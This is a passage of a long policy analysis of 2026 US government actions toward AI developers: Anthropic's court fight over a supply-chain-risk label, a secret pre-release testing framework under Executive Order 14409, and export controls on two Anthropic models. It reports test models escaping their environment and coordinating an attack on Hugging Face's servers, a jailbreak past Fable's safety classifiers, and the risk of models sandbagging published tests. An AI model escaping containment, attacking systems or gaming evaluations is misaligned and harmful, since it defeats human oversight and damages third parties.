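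Lin cancelled the designation under the 2010 statute and Hegseth's wider ban on commerce with Anthropic, which the government conceded no statute authorized. She also permanently barred agencies from carrying out the president's directive. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and officials may still end the relationship by ordinary lawful means.

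### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the exclusion under the 2018 act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 definition, Bot Mutiny reports, but they held that the 2018 definition is broader.

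Katsas gave "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 act their dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" is to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it. On his reading, Anthropic met the definition because it controls what Claude will do, through training and contract terms, and declines to allow certain uses. Katsas accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

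Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority thought this irrelevant, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin discusses only one such incident, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

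The majority was also more lenient toward the department on procedure. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice, claiming urgency. On March 19 the department sent Anthropic its supporting materials, the company responded, and on June 3 Hegseth declined to change his decision. The judges concluded that Anthropic could no longer show harm from the missing notice. They also held that, because the department needed to move quickly, a hearing after the fact satisfied the Constitution. In their view, Hegseth could reject milder measures, make "a clean break," and avoid a slow inquiry into every contractor's every use of Claude.

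The two courts disagreed on free speech after looking at the same events. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for that advocacy. Hegseth's post gives some support to each court, since it complains about both the company's rhetoric and its wish for a "veto".

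Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should be read in light of those terms. She concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, and that the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She added that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

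A company might sell satellite maps to the Pentagon under a licence that forbids using them to select targets. On Katsas's reading, the company is controlling its product to refuse a use, and an agency head who considers that dangerous could exclude it. On Henderson's reading, the company would be a supply-chain risk if it secretly blurred the maps, but the licence would only be a reason to buy from another supplier.

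### Is a usage limit a veto?

The Pentagon's argument is strongest when it describes a particular operation. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander could plan an operation on those terms. Even a well-intentioned supplier creates uncertainty if officers cannot tell in advance what it will permit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) raises this objection to Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military must be able to demand more certainty from a supplier it depends on. There is also a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president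 who misuses a weapon but cannot remove a software company's board.

All of this supports dropping Claude, but it does much less to explain why the department needed a security label to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on administrative law, also contrasts what the department did with simply winding down the relationship.

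The strongest argument for a security exclusion is that it also covers subcontractors. If the Pentagon merely stopped buying from Anthropic, it could still receive Claude inside other companies' products. But Michael never gave this reason in his memorandum, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with a risky subcontractor.

The history of both laws favours Anthropic. In 2010 a Senate committee wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats the 2018 act was meant to address. The text favours the company less. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary"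 in 2010, and it attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Katsas's reading is possible, though it turns an enforceable usage limit into grounds for a security exclusion.

The government's conduct makes it hard to believe that it really feared sabotage. Within about a week, Hegseth treated Anthropic both as a company he might force to help and as one too dangerous to keep using. In April, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, according to news reports in the record of Lin's case. But under Katsas's reading, the 2018 act did not require the department to fear sabotage, so this evidence helped Anthropic much more in the San Francisco court than in the Washington one.

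### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the panel gave the defense secretary and other agency heads "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

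In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The parties had not settled, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

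### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order made the "any lawful use" clause a condition of the Pentagon's AI contracts, classified or not. A developer that signs such a contract can still publish a usage policy for its other customers but cannot hold the military to it. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

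OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced a Pentagon deal on the day of the break. The deal covered classified systems, according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an anonymous online study. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was a competitor writing on the day he lost the customer, so his verdict deserves some caution. Still, a safety layer on a military network protects a developer's limits only if it can block a request or report it to someone outside, and Claude Gov's monitor could do neither.

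Some OpenAI employees were uneasy about the precedent and joined Google employees, all in their personal capacities, in filing a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the San Francisco case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions could chill professional debate about AI's catastrophic risks. Developers also have a financial reason not to insist on limits, since doing so now risks their sales to every Pentagon contractor as well as their own Pentagon contracts.

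### What contractors must do

The D.C. Circuit let the exclusion take effect in April, and while that decision stands, companies may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In the memorandum, the chief information officer told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future defence contracts. Contractors therefore have to find and replace Claude in what they supply, including in products they buy from others.

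The duty is much narrower than the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic that Hegseth announced in February. Lin struck down that ban, so an aircraft maker can still use Claude in its personnel office or on a job for an airline. It can also use Claude on work for civilian agencies, because Lin's injunction prevents those agencies from enforcing the president's directive.

It is less clear how to treat existing work that Claude helped produce. Suppose an engineer used Claude to write part of a program two years ago, and the contractor now wants to sell that program to the Navy. The program contains no copy of the model, and Anthropic cannot influence it. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted" work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which supported Anthropic in court,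 warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also makes contractors' own licence terms a source of risk.

Many firms may find it easier to stop using Claude entirely than to keep it out of only part of their business. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping all of Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Lin's ruling removed the broadest of those restrictions, but contractors may still choose to stop buying from Anthropic.

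## Secret tests before a model's release

In April 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. The company worried that people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had anything similar.

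Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. A flaw may be one line of code that fails to check how long a password is. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to take over the machine, and a skilled person may need weeks to write one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

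A seven-month lead gives defenders only a little time. By late June OpenAI had a comparable model, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity.

### Civilian testing and a cancelled signing

The government already had a way to test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered theirs for voluntary testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. AI Law Wiki (2026), an online reference, reports that CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The institute opposed going beyond voluntary testing. It argued that developers could give CAISI any model with new abilities a few weeks before release without a new law, and that a formal checkpoint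 would eventually become a political weapon.

The White House was planning a larger role for itself. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Mythos had led Trump to reverse course. Fifteen months after setting out to free AI from government constraints, he was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the strongest models. He was due to sign an executive order on May 21 with technology executives around him, but called it off hours beforehand after a top adviser and some of the executives objected. Axios added that he had never much wanted to regulate AI.

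Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change was to cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review in the May draft as mandatory. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares the signed order with a leaked draft and treats the review as voluntary in both. The post is probably right, since it works from the leaked wording.

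### Section 3 of the order

The new procedure is in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump gave three officials 60 days to build it: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the agency that protects civilian networks). They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI, which had been central to Biden's 2024 arrangement.

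The procedure begins with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. A hacking benchmark might give a model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets without help. The officials must also choose a threshold, the result at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

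The NSA director then makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Read strictly, the loosely drafted sentence lets the director choose the threshold, but Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take it to cover decisions on individual models too. The federation objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether it has been met, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

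Next, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the day it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often misdescribed this as a 30-day review before public release. A company that wants to supply a group of banks on April 1 would give the government access on March 2 at the earliest. The order sets no date by which the public must get the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) concludes that the model could stay with a small circle indefinitely if the developer and the government agree.

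The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The order gives no criteria for choosing among possible partners. The law firm A&O Shearman, quoted by Just Security, noticed this within a day and told companies to approach the agencies early if they wanted to be chosen.

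Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and a later clause expressly preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

Making the NSA the judge creates a conflict of interest. The agency is a sensible place to test a hacking model because it has the government's best hackers, but its job also includes breaking into foreign networks. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One, the New York Times had reported that month that the agency was trying out Mythos on the defences of American military networks and testing its ability to find weaknesses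 in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use. The government has not published the terms that determine whether these limits stop the NSA from using a model operationally during the 30 days, or from keeping secret a flaw that the model has found.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through something like this, before the framework existed. On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit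 next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The two offices did not publicly cite any legal authority for the request.

OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a limited preview and told the government who was taking part. Altman presented this as "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public that month.

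The restriction lasted 12 days, less than half the time the order allows for government access alone. Altman had told his staff to expect a couple of weeks. The restriction was a small inconvenience for most customers, but Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that it was among the most important changes in AI for years, because developers had been rapidly overtaking one another and that competition had driven progress. American developers could now be slowed in a way that their Chinese rivals were not.

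Officials never said publicly what they tested in those 12 days, what result worried them, or what OpenAI changed. The government may have found a serious weakness and made OpenAI fix it, or it may equally have found nothing and spent the 12 days collecting the signatures.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had commented on a draft. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret, and observers had expected to read it. The official replied that the framework being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

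The next day White House staff went through the document with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that researchers, allied governments and companies that were not invited still did not know what it said. The invited companies did not get a copy and could not scan or photograph the final text, and a month later they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

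Outsiders know about the document's contents from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model must be closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national-security risks". One of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their release form.

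Two of these choices leave large gaps. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. If hacking ability is the danger, the exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds and easier to explain commercially. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended the meetings, and its chief executive, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

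The other gap is timing. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 joined the attack, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for customers comes too late for such an accident, and the framework has no process for reporting one publicly.

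Civilian testing also became less open. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. In a September 9 letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and working details. They also feared that showing the document only to the largest companies would entrench those companies. Smaller laboratories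 had the same complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the participants and the criteria for access, but not for the classified benchmark. The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House set up under the same order and announced in a short press release. Congress has some leverage over GOLD EAGLE because the clearinghouse relies on a law that shields companies from liability when they share information, and that law was due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress extended it.

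CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### Whether this is licensing

A licence, in the ordinary legal sense, is a permission without which an act is unlawful. By that definition the United States does not license AI models. OpenAI would have broken no published rule if it had ignored the White House on June 26 and released GPT-5.6 to everyone. The critics' claim is that companies and officials now behave as though a licence were necessary. A useful comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval a company needs before it can sell a new drug:

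| | FDA approval of a new drug | Order 14409 as written | GPT-5.6 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Presidential order that names no statute | Request from two White House offices |
| Release without approval | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Standard | Published | Classified threshold | Undisclosed |
| Duration | Published target dates | Up to 30 days' government access, then no limit on the trusted-partner stage | 12 days from preview to reported approval |
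| Reasons | Written, to the applicant | Test results shared "as appropriate" | None made public |
| Appeal | Within the agency, then in court | None provided | None provided |

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now controls the same three things as a licensing agency: the standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else gets it. He sees the export-control order against Anthropic as the missing penalty, since every developer has seen what can happen. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may have to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, but he wants disclosure and court review to come with that power. He points out that without published rules, an administration could make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave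 out the other's. Conner (2026) pursued the argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October.

Libertarians reached much the same conclusion. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that the arrangement is worse than an "FDA for AI", which he would also oppose, because an FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and hear appeals. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

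The weakest part of this case is Londoño's claim that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. He cites what happened to Anthropic, but he also reports Anthropic's statement that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that is true, the episode shows that cooperation does not protect a developer, which is alarming in a different way. OpenAI also did not cooperate only because of what happened to Anthropic. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the June 12 order.

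A Just Security article argues that companies also cooperate because the arrangement benefits the largest developers, which help write the rules and choose the partners, and can present themselves as responsible while smaller rivals are left out. Some evidence supports this. Altman publicly endorsed the June order, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for mandatory testing of advanced systems. But OpenAI objected when the government's preferences delayed its own product. Both motives probably play a part, and neither depends on a statute.

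The government first points to the text of the order, which is voluntary and disclaims licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls that disclaimer the order's most important clause because it ruled out an FDA for AI, but concedes that the order also creates the structures a mandatory system would need. Axios' source denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand with GPT-5.6. The model had "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted to know that the safeguards were adequate before millions of people could use it. OpenAI got its approval in under two weeks, and an administration that wanted to hold the industry back could have taken much longer.

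This defence became harder to sustain on December 6, when VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He named no models and gave no source for the quoted claim, so it may partly refer to the Anthropic and OpenAI cases already in the news. VandeHei was favourable, and thought it smart for the government to cooperate with the companies on encryption. Two days later, Barrett (2026) reported the agency's denial in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, but the agency was responding specifically to reports about code-breaking research.

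If officials have rejected models and developers have accepted those decisions, then the strongest closed American models are in effect subject to licensing, though no law requires it. Open models are exempt, and the NSA will probably never contact developers with less advanced systems. The arrangement is described as voluntary, but no developer is publicly known to have refused, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did.

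### Why the benchmark is secret

The White House has not publicly explained why the benchmark must be classified, but there are good reasons to classify it. Realistic hacking tasks may rely on unpatched flaws or on techniques the NSA uses against foreign networks, and publishing the tasks would reveal these to attackers. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the published tasks while it stayed just as capable on others, which would make the test unreliable. If the list of models above the threshold were public, a foreign intelligence service could use it to identify which weights were worth stealing.

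These reasons for secrecy are strongest for the NSA's test questions, which none of the government's critics here is asking to see. They are weaker for the threshold, which officials could describe in general terms, and they barely apply to the procedure. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell candidates what skills they need, how long the test takes and how to complain about the result.

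Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes publishing a threshold above which models would undergo the secret test. The threshold could be a level of computing power or capability, so developers would know when to expect a review, while the hacking tasks would stay classified. Computing power would be a poor measure, since very capable models can fall below such a threshold, as they already do under the state laws. A score on a public hacking test would be a better measure, though developers could try to keep their models just below the threshold.

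The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding a second examiner, chosen from research centres that the government funds and outside organisations run. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. But because the Pentagon funds them, they would be better at catching the NSA's technical errors than at resisting its wishes. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would reveal no secrets.

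### What a developer cannot know or contest

A developer that was not at the August meeting cannot tell from any public document whether its next model is likely to be covered. To find out, it has to ask the government and let it examine the model. It also cannot read the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before deciding whether to take part. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that such firms would stay away, which would leave the government without information on the models it already knew least about.

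If officials find that a submitted model exceeds the threshold, they may share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate". But the LessWrong post points out that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers who understand the model might never see the result. They might not know whether the testers attacked a practice network with ordinary defences or with none, or whether the test covered the model alone or the product with the filters customers would encounter. A model can look dangerous without those filters and fairly harmless with them. Without the tasks and the scoring, the engineers cannot repeat the test, show that it went wrong, or know which changes would bring the model below the threshold.

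The company also cannot check whether the government treats its competitors the same way. If a rival's model came out after 12 days and its own was still waiting after 40, the reason might be a worse score, a shortage of testers or a grudge. Its customers and investors know even less. Protect Democracy notes that two leading developers were reportedly preparing very large share offerings at the time, and a buyer of a company's shares would want to know about a secret objection to its main product. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that a hidden evaluation does not help anyone work out, after a failure, whether somebody set the model up badly or the fault was unforeseeable.

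A company would find it difficult to sue over the request. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The company keeps its rights under the Constitution and other laws, but courts applying the Administrative Procedure Act generally review only final agency action. A request that the company has accepted probably doesn't qualify. Refusing the request might not produce a reviewable decision either, until officials used another power. If they sent an export-control letter, the company could challenge that formal order, though mainly on constitutional grounds.

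## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the requirement the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

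### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to a Mythos model through the program in early June.

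Two pieces of news then alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, writes that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, reportedly about the abilities of frontier models in general. On June 11 a report spread that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, an online commentary, traces that claim to a series of misunderstandings about a test exercise. It considers the actual result important but says that some people in government overreacted.

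Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence for access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

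The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these shows whether a customer in Ohio is American or British. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic could not verify their citizenship in one evening, so it disabled both models for everyone. Allied governments and companies lost access too, as did Anthropic's own staff.

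Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls could let a developer keep serving Americans under a similar order, but the developer would have to collect identity documents from people who now use chatbots without them.

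### Two accounts of the flaw

The government's version comes mainly from a June 13 post by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

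Officials also accused Anthropic of disregarding the June 2 executive order by releasing Fable without explicit approval, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The order, however, made government testing voluntary. The White House also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) identifies the concern as a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

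Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic's June 30 post added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company had by then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company said its classifiers deliberately block some harmless security work to leave a margin for error, and that the bypass had only unblocked work within this margin.

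Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in this result, but some outsiders supported it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that they concerned prompts for defensive work.

The government has offered much less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. In July, he told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached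 a different view before June 12, but if so, the department has not published it.

Sacks was right that Anthropic could fix the reported bypass. Within two and a half weeks, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often, which helps explain why Anthropic might have resisted fixing a flaw it considered minor.

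### The legal basis

Export controls usually start from a public list. Each item on it has a classification number that helps determine where it may go without a licence. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added model weights to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so on June 12 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Such letters are normally confidential, but Bloomberg published this one four days later.

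Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for a foreign military's intelligence work. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the choice odd because the section concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The section could support a ban on supplying Fable to a Chinese military intelligence unit, but it is a poor basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada.

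The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That describes a frontier model much better, but the same section also imposes procedural duties. Four House members asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said section 4817 required. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters did not need one. His answer explains the procedure for the letter, but not how the department met the statute's conditions.

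Both provisions also apply only when there is an export or transfer. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, and the rules also cover moving it between foreign countries or within one. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

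The regulations exempt published software, which under § 734.7 includes software that has been widely disseminated. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this gives Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the controls. The exemption fits Fable better than Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It also creates a dilemma for the government over whether letting people use a model online counts as releasing it. If it does, Anthropic had already released Fable to the world on June 9, and the exemption might apply. If it doesn't, the deemed-export rule does not cover Fable's ordinary users.

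### Three people under the order

Anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough computing power could run it, so the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the clearest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to them is probably a release. If so, giving them to a Canadian researcher in Anthropic's San Francisco office would be a deemed export to Canada. Canada is not one of section 744.22's target countries, so that section would be a weak ground for requiring a licence, and the department would have to rely on section 4817. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

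An Indian engineer in California, on a work visa, uses Fable through a website. The engineer reads the model's answers but never sees its weights, design or source code. Because this happens inside the United States, the government has to show that it counts as a release, an argument the Harvard Law Review essay calls "a considerable stretch". In 2016 BIS said potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. If the essay is right, Commerce had no power to stop the engineer from using Fable.

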